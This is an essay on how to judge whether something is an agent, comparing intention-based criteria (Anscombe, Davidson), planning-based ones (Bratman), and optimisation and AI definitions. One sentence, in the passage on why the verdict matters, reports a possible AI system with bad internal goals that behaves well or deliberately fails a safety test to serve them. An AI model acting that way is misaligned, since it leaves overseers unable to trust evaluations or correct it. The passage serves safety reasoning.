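# How to judge whether something is an agent: intention, planning and optimisation as criteria

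## What must be settled before calling something an agent

In the most general sense, an agent is something that acts. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what a thing needs before its behaviour counts as acting. Some require intentions or plans. Others require only that the thing steers outcomes towards a target, or that people predict it best by treating it as if it had a goal.

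Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Set to 20 degrees, it switches a heater on when the room gets colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. Nobody would say it intends to keep anyone warm, yet the room stays near 20 degrees through cold nights and opened windows, and a person who knew only the setting could predict this without looking at the wiring. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, accepted the thermostat as an agent of the simplest sort. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rejects it because a thermostat only compares the current temperature with its setting. Both sides are right about how thermostats work, but they differ in their criterion and in choices that people tend to make without stating them before they apply one: which system they are judging, what they want the verdict for, and what they will accept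 as evidence.

### The basic notions

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an action, such as a bird flapping its wings, from something that merely happens to a thing, such as a wall being knocked over by a wrecking ball. The bird's movement starts in the bird. The standard view in philosophy is stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it holds that action depends on intentional action, and on one common version an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was her turning on the light on purpose. If a spasm had thrown her hand against the switch, there would have been no action.

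The distinction between agents and other things is hard to ground in physics. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that the same laws of physics hold whether or not a human being is present, so if those laws fix everything that happens, it is unclear what an agent could "make happen". *Agency in Physics* (2020) responds with a less demanding notion of agency, in which "the agent" is simply the system whose physical links a given account leaves out. On this view, wind driving air down a mountainside can be an agent that compresses a gas, just as a person pushing a piston can. This may suit thermodynamics, but it does not explain what people have that wind lacks, and most of the criteria in use are meant to identify that difference.

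A goal, loosely, is a state of affairs that behaviour is directed at, such as the room being at 20 degrees. An intention is more than a goal. It is a state of being set on doing something, and it can explain and guide the action that follows. Philosophers once tried to analyse an intention as a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it, but most philosophers of action have since abandoned this view. A plan is a partial, revisable commitment to future action that shapes later reasoning. For example, a host who has decided to have the flat warm by eight may not yet know when she will light the stove, but she has stopped considering whether to stay out until nine.

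The remaining notions come from engineering and mathematics. An objective is a ranking or score of outcomes, and to optimise is to bring about outcomes that rank high on it. An observer could score a thermostat's results by their distance from 20 degrees, whether or not the device contains such a score. An optimising system is a physical system that moves towards a small set of target configurations from many starting points, despite disturbances. A policy is the rule that relates a system's output to its input. The thermostat's policy is roughly "turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise". Anything with inputs and outputs has a policy in this sense, so having one doesn't show whether something is an agent.

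Intention, planning and optimisation do not always occur together. A person can intend to keep a room at 20 degrees and fail all winter. Anyone who calls something an agent therefore has to say which criterion it meets.

### Where the system ends

A thermostat on its own takes in a temperature and puts out a switching signal, while the thermostat and heater together put out heat. If the system also includes the designer, it contains someone who can notice that the arrangement is failing and build a different one.

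Where we draw a system's boundary can change whether it counts as an agent, even when the facts and the criterion stay the same. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if the consequences of that behaviour changed. If someone alters how a heater works, its thermostat, already on the wall, carries on as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. But designers who had known about the altered heater would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process (the design, training or selection that produced it) does qualify.

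The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is unclear in other cases besides thermostats. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. They also describe a learning program built on a neural network, where the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers. The choice of boundary matters because it can change which policy is best for the agent. Franklin and Graesser discuss Sumpy, a program that looked after files on a Unix computer. One part moved through the file system, another compressed files, another made backups, and the last put the program to sleep when the machine was busy. Each part met their definition of an agent, so Sumpy could be counted as one agent or four. On their account, whether something is an agent also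 depends on its surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light.

Biehl tries to find a system's boundary by a neutral method before taking up agency. He looks for patterns spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, and he calls these patterns entities. He notes that soap bubbles also have this property, so finding a good boundary doesn't settle whether something is an agent. Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that every part of the judgement, including the boundary, is relative to an observer's frame of reference.

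### What the verdict is for

Someone who only wants to predict a room's temperature can say that the thermostat "wants" 20 degrees and will usually be right. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in 1978 that such talk is useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair a machine (quoted in Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995, *Intelligent Agents*). But its usefulness depends on what else the predictor knows. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's observation that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does but gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical account.

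Saying that a thermostat "wants 20 degrees" may predict the temperature well, but it does not make the thermostat responsible if the pipes freeze. The tenant may instead blame the landlord, the installer or the manufacturer. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that naturalistic accounts of moral responsibility typically presuppose an agent that deliberates, so it sets aside the broad sense in which a thermostat or a cell is agent-like. Confusion arises when a speaker calls something an agent by the loose standard and a listener assumes it meets the strict one. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds this in the marketing of AI products, where companies describe software that "pursues goals" for its users and journalists then ask whether the software is to blame. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) likewise distinguishes "agent" as a technical term from the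 philosophical notion of agency.

Assessing how dangerous a system is requires knowing which outcomes it would push towards in conditions that nobody has yet tried. Whether it can be blamed doesn't matter for this purpose, because a system can push hard towards a harmful outcome without deserving blame. Its good behaviour so far may not show what it would do in new conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a worrying case in which a system with bad internal goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so served those goals.

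The consequences of error also differ. Wrongly treating a system as an agent probably wastes some inspection time in a safety review, but in court it may let a negligent person escape responsibility. It therefore seems reasonable to use an inclusive criterion in safety reviews and a demanding one in court, and doing so need not be inconsistent.

### What counts as evidence

The third edition (2023) of a widely used textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth says, in the section *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, that "An agent is judged solely by how it acts." But the same behaviour can fit too many goals. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, whatever its input. It too fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20". A scoring that gives every outcome zero is even consistent with any behaviour, since it makes no choice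 better than another. To rule such readings out, an observer must intervene on the system or bring in an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

Looking inside a system may give firmer evidence of agency than its behaviour does, but what is found there also needs interpreting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises most definitions for relying on what a system can do, since quite different processes may produce the same performance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses an experiment by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had been trained with a sparse or a dense loss function (roughly, occasional or plentiful feedback). They took sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness, so the classifiers' results can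 be no more reliable as evidence of goals than that assumption.

The 2026 evaluation of language-model agents combines two methods. It compares a system's actions with an optimal policy, then decodes the system's internal activity to find how it represents its surroundings and its next steps, and checks whether the actions make sense given those representations. This is better than either method alone because a system that represents its surroundings wrongly can act sensibly and still fail, but it depends on the decoding being right.

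A thing's history is another kind of evidence. Franklin and Graesser require that an agent pursue "its own agenda", which they allow to come from evolved drives or from a designer. Finding out which requires knowing how the thing came to exist. Suppose two thermostats are physically identical, but one was built to regulate heat and the other was assembled by chance in a scrapyard. A criterion can treat them differently if it depends on their origins, but not if it depends only on their behaviour.

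Lastly, we must settle whether a system is an agent just because it is useful to describe it as one. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that attributing such states is appropriate when it supports successful predictions. Realists reply that the system must really have the right internal states. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws on Dennett to make a more cautious claim, that the usefulness of ascribing agency is at least good evidence that the agency is real. On that view, finding a simple mechanism inside the system could overturn the conclusion that it is an agent. The finding would change nothing if agency consisted in usefulness, so long as the description still predicted well.

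### How wide the word runs

In its broadest sense, "agent" covers anything that brings about a change in something else, and in that sense agents are nearly everywhere. The first edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2010), comes close to this usage. Its examples of agents include a person, a dog and a worm, but also the wind, gravity and a lamp. Poole and Mackworth call an agent "purposive" only if it prefers some states of the world to others and acts to reach the ones it prefers, and they group the rest as "nature". They treat whether a dog is purposive as a modelling assumption that may suit one application and not another.

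By the third edition, Poole and Mackworth had removed the lamp and gravity from the opening list of agents and added companies and countries. They still describe wind and rain as agents that are arguably not computational. The section *Agents Situated in Environments* still distinguishes purposive agents from nature. Both editions present the thermostat as an agent with embedded preferences. Poole and Mackworth remark that an agent's preferences are often its designer's.

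Franklin and Graesser wanted a narrower definition that would separate agents from ordinary computer programs. They started from a popular definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which counts a thing as an agent if we can regard it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. They noted that every program is an agent under this definition if taking input counts as perceiving and giving output counts as acting. Their own definition adds that the system must act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change what it reads next. They thought this class was still too large to be very useful without further properties, such as learning or planning.

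Wooldridge and Jennings had meanwhile separated a weak notion of agent from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense is a computer system that

- operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions,
- communicates with other agents,
- responds in good time to changes around it, and
- takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

Wooldridge and Jennings's weaker notion of an agent already excludes the wind. Their stronger notion adds that people conceptualise or implement the system in terms they would usually apply to humans, such as belief and intention. Since either is enough, a system can qualify because its designers think of it in mental terms, which doesn't show that it has an intention. Wooldridge and Jennings gave their definitions partly because they worried that "agent" would otherwise become a "noise" term.

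Thirty years later, Bent (2025) argued in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that something of the kind had happened. Bent points to two papers from the same AI conference. In one, the "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are systems trained by reward to play games such as hide and seek. Bent proposes minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, keep track of the environment's state between interactions, and pursue goals through multi-step planning, "not just optimization". Systems that meet these requirements are then graded on five dimensions, including autonomy and learning.

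Bent considers the objection that a strict definition would stifle research, and replies that the current looseness does more harm than good. Others might object that five dimensions are too few for complex systems, or that nobody would adopt the scheme. Bent replies that researchers can add dimensions, and can use the scheme as a tool without anyone enforcing it. These replies are reasonable, but Bent does not apply the scheme entirely consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they do not learn, although learning is not among the minimum requirements, and counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent even though it cannot improve with experience.

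Others would rely less on the word "agent". *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) doubts that such an unsettled concept can be a foundation for AI research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still finds no widely accepted definition and warns that researchers may be evaluating very different systems under the same name.

Stipulating a definition can clear up some of this confusion, but it cannot settle the underlying disagreement. Bent's phrase "not just optimization" excludes the starting point of Abel and colleagues, who describe agency as a capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. The two accounts contradict each other only if there is a single concept of agency for them to be right or wrong about.

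Whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether the standard theory of intentional action is meant to cover all agency or only one central kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues that even a bacterium has "minimal agency", because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to stay alive, though it represents no goal. The bacterium would be a counterexample to the theory as an account of all agency, but not as an account of one central kind, since it would then have a more basic kind. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) takes a further option from the philosopher Leonard Dung, which is to give each system a profile across several dimensions instead of a yes or no.

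Distinguishing kinds of agency is attractive because it lets Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent while Bent requires planning. But someone must still explain why these are all kinds of agency and not separate things that share a name. Having a more demanding kind of agency also doesn't guarantee having the simpler ones. Minimal agency in Barandiaran's sense requires a metabolism that maintains itself, which no present machine has. A machine that formed intentions and carried out plans could therefore have the demanding kind of agency without the minimal one.

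## How to check for intention

Philosophers who tie agency to intention usually judge a single event first and the agent afterwards. To apply their test, you pick an event, such as a man's arm moving up and down, and look for a description under which he did it intentionally, such as "pumping water". You then ask what made it intentional under that description. If no such description exists, the event was not an action. If one does, the man can act intentionally and is therefore an agent by this criterion.

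Most of the disagreement is about what makes an action intentional. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, explained this by the reasons a person can give for what she is doing and her knowledge that she is doing it. Donald Davidson explained it by the action's causes in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of his philosophical essays, the first of which dates from 1963.

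### Anscombe's question

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense, one that asks for a reason for acting. Citing a cause may not give such a reason. For example, someone who knocked a cup off a table because she was startled can explain why it happened, but she did not do it for a reason.

It helps to check whether the person can reject the question. She can if she truthfully says that she did not know she was doing the thing, or if the movement was involuntary. But Anscombe saw that "involuntary" is as hard to explain as "intentional", so she picked out one class of involuntary movements without using the word. A person knows about these movements without observing them, but could learn their cause only by observation. An example is the spasm that sometimes jerks the body on the way to sleep. Answering "for no particular reason"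 does not reject the question, since a man who doodles for no particular reason still does so intentionally. But Anscombe thought that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down. If we ask why, the answer is that he is operating a pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he is replenishing a house's water supply. If we ask why again, he is poisoning the people who live there, because someone has poisoned the water. Each answer gives an intention with which he does what the previous answer described. On her view, he is performing one action, which has all these descriptions. If his vigorous pumping also scares a squirrel, he does not scare it intentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the questions can continue into the future, but the answers then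 give only his further intention. For instance, he may be killing the household to bring about world peace, but he is not already bringing about world peace by pumping.

Now suppose the man knows that the water is poisonous but says that he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this kind of answer does not make the poisoning intentional. Other philosophers put foreseen side effects in a middle category, neither intentional nor unintentional. On either view he is an agent, because he pumped the water intentionally, and he may well be to blame for the deaths.

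The man might also be lying. Anscombe asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. She thought observers could often tell without such statements, because a true description of what someone is doing is often also a true description of what he intends. Someone who sees a man working a pump can usually say with fair certainty that he intends to pump.

### Knowing what one is doing

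Someone writing on a blackboard knows what they are writing without having to look, while a spectator has to look to find out. Anscombe called the writer's knowledge "non-observational". People also know the position of their limbs without observation, so such knowledge is not enough for intentional action.

Anscombe illustrated what is special about knowledge of one's own actions with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective wrote down "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. A person's knowledge of what she is doing, which Anscombe called practical knowledge, is like the shopper's list because it is the standard her action has to meet.

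Davidson doubted that acting intentionally requires knowing that one is doing so. He imagined a man who presses hard on a page, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. The man does not know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is surely making ten copies intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that Anscombe's defenders reply that it depends on whether the man can try again. If he can check the copies and make more, he may well know that he is making ten, since people can be making something they have not finished. If he has only one try, ten legible copies would be too much a matter of luck to count as intentional.

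John Schwenkler describes a harder case. A man is filling one of several cisterns to poison a household. He knows that some of them are broken but not which, and his happens to be sound. He is in full control and has a reason for what he does, yet he can say only that he thinks he is filling the cistern. Some philosophers therefore weaken the requirement. In Davidson's version, a person must know what she is doing under at least one description that makes it intentional. The man at the cistern passes if he knows that he is pumping. This weaker requirement seems sufficient for a test of agency, because an event is an action if it is intentional under even one description.

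### Davidson's reasons and causes

According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the "primary reason" for the action. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing fancy. It need not be a judgement that the action is worthwhile. Davidson wrote that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

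A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. The woman who alerted a burglar by turning on her light had a reason for turning it on, but none for alerting him. Davidson and Anscombe thought she performed only one action. Others, such as Alvin Goldman, count several, but on their view she still alerts the burglar only by doing something else intentionally.

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a man who wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help may exercise only because his friends go to the same gym. Davidson argued that the man exercises *because* he wants to lose weight only if this desire and belief cause him to exercise. For Davidson, then, a primary reason must cause the action as well as justify it from the agent's point of view.

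The view that reasons cause actions was unpopular in 1963. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and he was mainly responsible for changing their minds. A. I. Melden had argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Signalling a turn is by definition done with the intention to signal, so on his view the intention could not be its cause. But a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, and the sun is still distinct from the burn. Others objected that causes require laws and that no strict laws link reasons to actions. Davidson replied that someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain of the cause without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows.

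Even with Davidson's test, it can be hard to tell which reason caused an action. A natural check is to ask what the person would have done without one of her reasons, and some researchers base formal definitions of intention in causal models on such comparisons. Her own account helps, but it can be wrong. In Davidson's example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson of experiments in which people gave reasons that could not have been the ones they acted on. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people partly work out their reasons by interpreting themselves, not that reasons are never causes.

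In 1963 Davidson thought that "the intention with which" someone acts does not refer to any state at all. By 1978 he regarded intending as the basic notion on which the other notions of intention depend. A person may want clean teeth and believe that this takes a visit to the dentist, yet stay at home until she intends to go. Most causal theorists now defend a version of the theory in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement.

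### The standard account and who can meet it

On the standard account, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. Anscombe is usually counted among the founders of this account. People can accept it without accepting Davidson's view that intentional actions are those with the right mental causes. Davidson's version is more demanding, because a candidate must have mental states that are about something, be able to connect them rationally, and act because of them. Those mental states must also cause the action in the right way, since an intention can bring about the intended result by a fluke.

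People readily see desires and beliefs even in simple animated shapes, so seeming to want things is weak evidence of wanting them. When a thirsty animal goes to a pool, we might explain this by saying that it wants water and believes there is water in the pool, but a more basic drive, which represents nothing, might explain the behaviour equally well. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that explanations based on such drives can sometimes replace those based on beliefs and desires.

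A candidate that represents things must also be able to combine what it represents. If a dog wants a biscuit and has seen someone move the biscuits to another cupboard, it should look in that cupboard. Davidson went much further and restricted attitudes such as belief to creatures with language. He thought that only a being with the concept of belief could have beliefs, and he assumed that animals lacked that concept. Few philosophers now deny that animals act, and some argue that animals can draw simple inferences or respond to reasons without language. Anscombe herself thought that animals could act intentionally. A cat stalking a bird is doing one thing for the sake of another, even though it cannot say so.

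These replies support the case for intention in cats and dogs more than in bacteria or thermostats. It is hard to find anything in a simple organism that represents a goal and combines with a representation of how to reach it. This problem is most serious for realists about such states. Those who, like Dennett, attribute intentions when doing so successfully predicts behaviour can attribute them much more widely.

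Requiring explicit reasoning would exclude many human actions too. An experienced driver changes gear, and a jazz musician responds to the rest of the band, without deliberating. Some philosophers conclude that skilled behaviour of this kind needs no mental representations. Defenders of the standard account reply that intentions need not be conscious, and that learned routines can serve them automatically. The driver's gear changes are part of driving home, which she does intend. Davidson likewise thought a cook could add spice to improve a stew without being aware of his reasons, provided he would have reasoned from them if he had been aware of them.

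In the 1980s, experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet seemed to cast doubt on whether even humans act on conscious intentions. Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, and found that a brain signal began about 350 milliseconds before they were conscious of the urge. He took this to show that people do not consciously initiate their movements. Most philosophers who have discussed the experiments reject that conclusion. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed and tested a model in which random fluctuations in brain activity determine when a person moves, but only if the person has no reason to choose one moment over another. Most everyday decisions involve such reasons, so Libet's result probably doesn't generalise to them.

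### Whether the agent disappears

A woman who has resolved to stop smoking may find herself lighting a cigarette. She wants to smoke and believes that lighting the cigarette will let her, and this desire and belief cause her hand to move. Davidson's test therefore counts her as acting intentionally, but she may feel that the craving moved her hand while she only watched.

David Velleman argued in 1992 that such disowned motives expose a flaw in the causal theory. It seems that a person can always disown the attitudes that move her, so the fact that they cause her movement does not "add up to the agent's being involved". Velleman looked for an attitude that nobody can disown, rather than a mysterious extra cause, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He thought that when this desire contributes to an action, it plays the part of the agent. Michael Bratman also thinks that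 full self-government needs something more, but he finds it in people's lasting policies about which desires to treat as reasons.

Alfred Mele replies that a desire cannot be the agent, because it does not deliberate or decide as agents do. He also thinks Velleman has misdescribed cases like the smoker's, since she does take part in what she does, though half-heartedly or with poor self-control. Mele's reply seems right if the aim is to decide whether something is an agent at all. Velleman may have identified what is missing from weak or alienated action, but it would be odd to say the smoker stops being an agent each time she gives in.

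Jennifer Hornsby objects more radically in *Agency and Alienation* that we should recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits, rather than search for her among the workings of a mind, with or without Velleman's extra desire. Hornsby has also argued that the causal theory has trouble with omissions because it searches in the wrong place. Suppose a lecturer stays away from a department party to protest against pay cuts. He expresses his dissatisfaction as much as a colleague who writes to the newspaper, but he could do it by sleeping through the party, with no bodily movement for his intention to cause. Randolph Clarke replies that an intention not to go can explain the absence much as other intentions explain movements. Carolina Sartorio objects that the best explanation is sometimes that the person failed to form an intention. Anyone applying the test should therefore be prepared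 to start from something a person did not do.

An older version of the worry is that if desires cause our movements, we are helpless victims of what goes on in us. Davidson replied that this assumes every cause has an agent behind it, either the person or something that pushes her around. But a person's own reasons can be causes with no agent behind them. This answers the claim that we are victims if our movements are caused, but it does not explain why movements caused by some states count as the person acting. Davidson acknowledged that his 1971 essay "Agency" had not provided an analysis of agency.

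### Whether an intention is a prior cause

On Anscombe's view, calling the man's movement "poisoning the household" places it in an order of means and ends, and his own understanding of that order helps make it the action it is. Philosophers call this a formal cause, meaning that it determines what kind of thing something is. Scholars still dispute whether she thought practical knowledge also produces the action, as an ordinary cause would. She denied that an extra feature accompanying an action makes it intentional, and that an inner act of intending determines what a person is really doing.

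Her followers add that an intention need not come before an action and trigger it. A woman writing a letter is still writing it when she stops to cook a snack, because she still thinks of herself as writing it and will go back to it. Michael Thompson and others see intending, preparing and doing as phases of one activity. Someone looking for an inner event just before the hand moves would miss this continuity. But causal theorists can accept that an intention may sustain an action as well as start it, so the example does not refute them.

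The harder problem for Anscombe's side is Davidson's point about the man at the gym, who has two reasons and acts on only one. Some philosophers who explain actions by their goals say that counterfactuals determine which reason someone acted on. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it not been delicious, but would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. These philosophers deny that such counterfactuals are true because of a causal relation between her mental states and her movements. A causal theorist will ask what does make them true, and the obvious answer is that her concern for her health caused her to eat it.

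The two approaches will usually lead to the same judgement about whether an adult who can speak acted intentionally, but they require different evidence. Someone following Anscombe would trace how the person's activities fit together as means and ends, and ask her about them. Someone following Davidson would also need evidence that the reasons she gives affected what she did.

### Guidance without intention

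In 1978 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same way because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the first seems to be acting, because it moves its own legs, yet few people would say that a spider has intentions in the full sense.

Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, which a theory that looks only at what came before will miss. He did not count every self-correcting process as guidance by the agent. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, for example, but this adjustment is made by a mechanism in her rather than by her. A test based on guidance would need to explain why a spider's control of its legs belongs to the spider when the control of the pupils does not belong to the person, and it isn't easy to say exactly why.

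According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, several causal theorists have responded by explaining how an intention can control a movement throughout its course, and most versions of the causal theory never confined control to what happens before the movement. This answers Frankfurt for people, but not for the spider, which guides its legs without an intention controlling them.

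The usual reply is that the standard account describes only one central kind, intentional agency, which leaves room for the bacterium's minimal agency and for what Tyler Burge calls "primitive agency". A critic might object that this defends the theory by narrowing it. Andrew Sims, for example, argues that people get their concept of an agent from a basic mental mechanism that treats agents as a distinct kind of thing, so a causal theory that claims to give the meaning of "agency" is false. Markus Schlosser, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replies that the theory need not be about the word's meaning and can instead be a claim about what intentional agency consists in, open to revision in light of new evidence.

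This reply is reasonable, but it limits what a negative result can show. An investigator who finds no description under which the spider's walk was intentional can conclude that the walk was not an intentional action, but she would need a different test to conclude that the spider is not an agent of any kind.

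## How to check for planning

Someone can decide on Tuesday to fly home on Sunday and do nothing about it until Saturday. The test for intentional action examines what made an event intentional, so there is nothing to apply it to in the days between. But the decision has already changed the traveller, who will now turn down a dinner on Sunday evening. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) builds a theory of intention around such cases and treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are usually incomplete. His theory suggests a different test of agency, which examines how a commitment made now affects what the candidate later considers and does.

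### Why a plan is more than a desire and a belief

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that desires and intentions follow different rules. This counts against the simplest alternative, that the traveller's intention is just a desire to fly home on Sunday plus a belief that she will. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both. But if he *intended* to do both while knowing this, he would be making a mistake, because intentions are supposed to fit together into one plan that could succeed if his beliefs are true.

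People also choose between options that they find equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can take one holiday a year and likes Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally. Once she decides on Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating and book a hotel, although she still thinks neither place is better. This is a problem for Davidson's later view that an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Intention*, Bratman asked what "desirable" means here. If it means better than any alternative, then on Davidson's view she cannot intend either holiday. If it means no worse than any alternative, she could intend both, despite knowing she can take only one.

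Eugene Chislenko accepts the first result and suggests that people in this position drift until one option stands out. That might work for a donkey between two identical bales of hay, because it will soon be nearer to one of them. It works less well when the options are so different that a small improvement in one would not break the tie. A few philosophers still try to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs, but they need to explain what changes when someone decides.

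In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman also gives two reasons why people need intentions for the future. Deliberation takes time, which people often lack at the moment of action, so it helps to decide earlier. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, which is difficult if nobody can count on what anyone will do.

### Three marks of a plan

Bratman's example is his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because of this intention, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he rules it out because he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a taxi or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he decides to take a taxi at six, he will normally try to take one at six without reconsidering.

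An investigator can check for each of these effects by changing the candidate's situation:

- Leave the means open, and see whether the candidate starts working them out.
- Offer an attractive option that would make the plan impossible, and see whether the candidate rules it out because of the plan.
- Disturb the attempt, and see whether the candidate adjusts what it is doing so that the plan still succeeds.

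A thermostat does something like the last of these when someone opens a window, but it doesn't work out how to warm the room, and it has no alternatives to choose between.

The marks matter most when two people expect the same result but only one of them plans it. In Bratman's best-known case, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length, two bombers are fighting the same enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the population by killing the children, and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, and after much worry he decides that the benefit of the attack outweighs this harm.

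Unlike Strategic Bomber, Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when the school is full. Now suppose each man considers moving some troops, which would be useful elsewhere but would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject the idea because it would ruin his plan, while Strategic Bomber can welcome it. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would change his target and Strategic Bomber would still aim at the plant. The deaths are therefore part of Terror Bomber's plan only, although both men foresee them. Bratman denies that Strategic Bomber *intends* to kill the children, but not that he kills them intentionally.

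In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the story leaves out what the bombers believe. Each might or might not believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, and might or might not believe that destroying the plant would, which gives sixteen combinations. Twelve of them make at least one bomber irrational. The two men share the same beliefs in only one of the remaining four, where both think that either attack would work. Di Nucci asks how the same aim and the same beliefs could lead to different intentions. He also thinks that the moral difference in this version comes from Terror Bomber's choosing to kill children when he believed a less terrible attack would work.

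This is a serious objection to using the case to defend a moral principle, but it matters less for the planning test. If two people can have the same aims and beliefs and still settle on different plans, an investigator can't infer either plan from those aims and beliefs. She has to look at what each person works out, rejects and adjusts.

People can also do something intentionally without having planned to do it. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. If he skilfully hits the first target, he seems to have hit it intentionally. But if he had intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he tried equally hard for both, and those intentions would conflict with what he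 knew. Bratman concludes that he intended only to try for each target.

Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies states that resemble intentions but aren't quite intentions. It may be simpler to say that the player intends to hit both targets, and that people can sometimes reasonably set aside the demand for consistency. On either view, pursuing two incompatible goals is not enough to show that someone can't plan.

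### Consistency, coherence and stability

Bratman thinks that plans are useful only if they meet three demands. They must be consistent with each other and with the planner's beliefs. They must also be means-end coherent, which means the planner fills in the steps by the time she believes she needs them. A traveller can meet this demand days before her flight without having thought about how to get to the airport, but she probably doesn't meet it if she still has no idea an hour before take-off. Finally, plans must be stable, because a traveller who reconsidered her flight every hour would gain little from having decided.

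It is harder to say how stable a plan has to be. The traveller must think again if the flight is cancelled, but not on merely hearing another reason to go home. Bratman is most interested in the cases between, such as a man who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might change his mind if he reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and could upset other plans built around this one. It is worth doing only if he would gain more from switching than he would lose by stopping to think. People rarely calculate this, so Bratman judges their habits of reconsideration by how well those habits serve them in the long run. But he says a person should reconsider when it is obvious that doing so would be worthwhile, unless she has reason to distrust her judgement.

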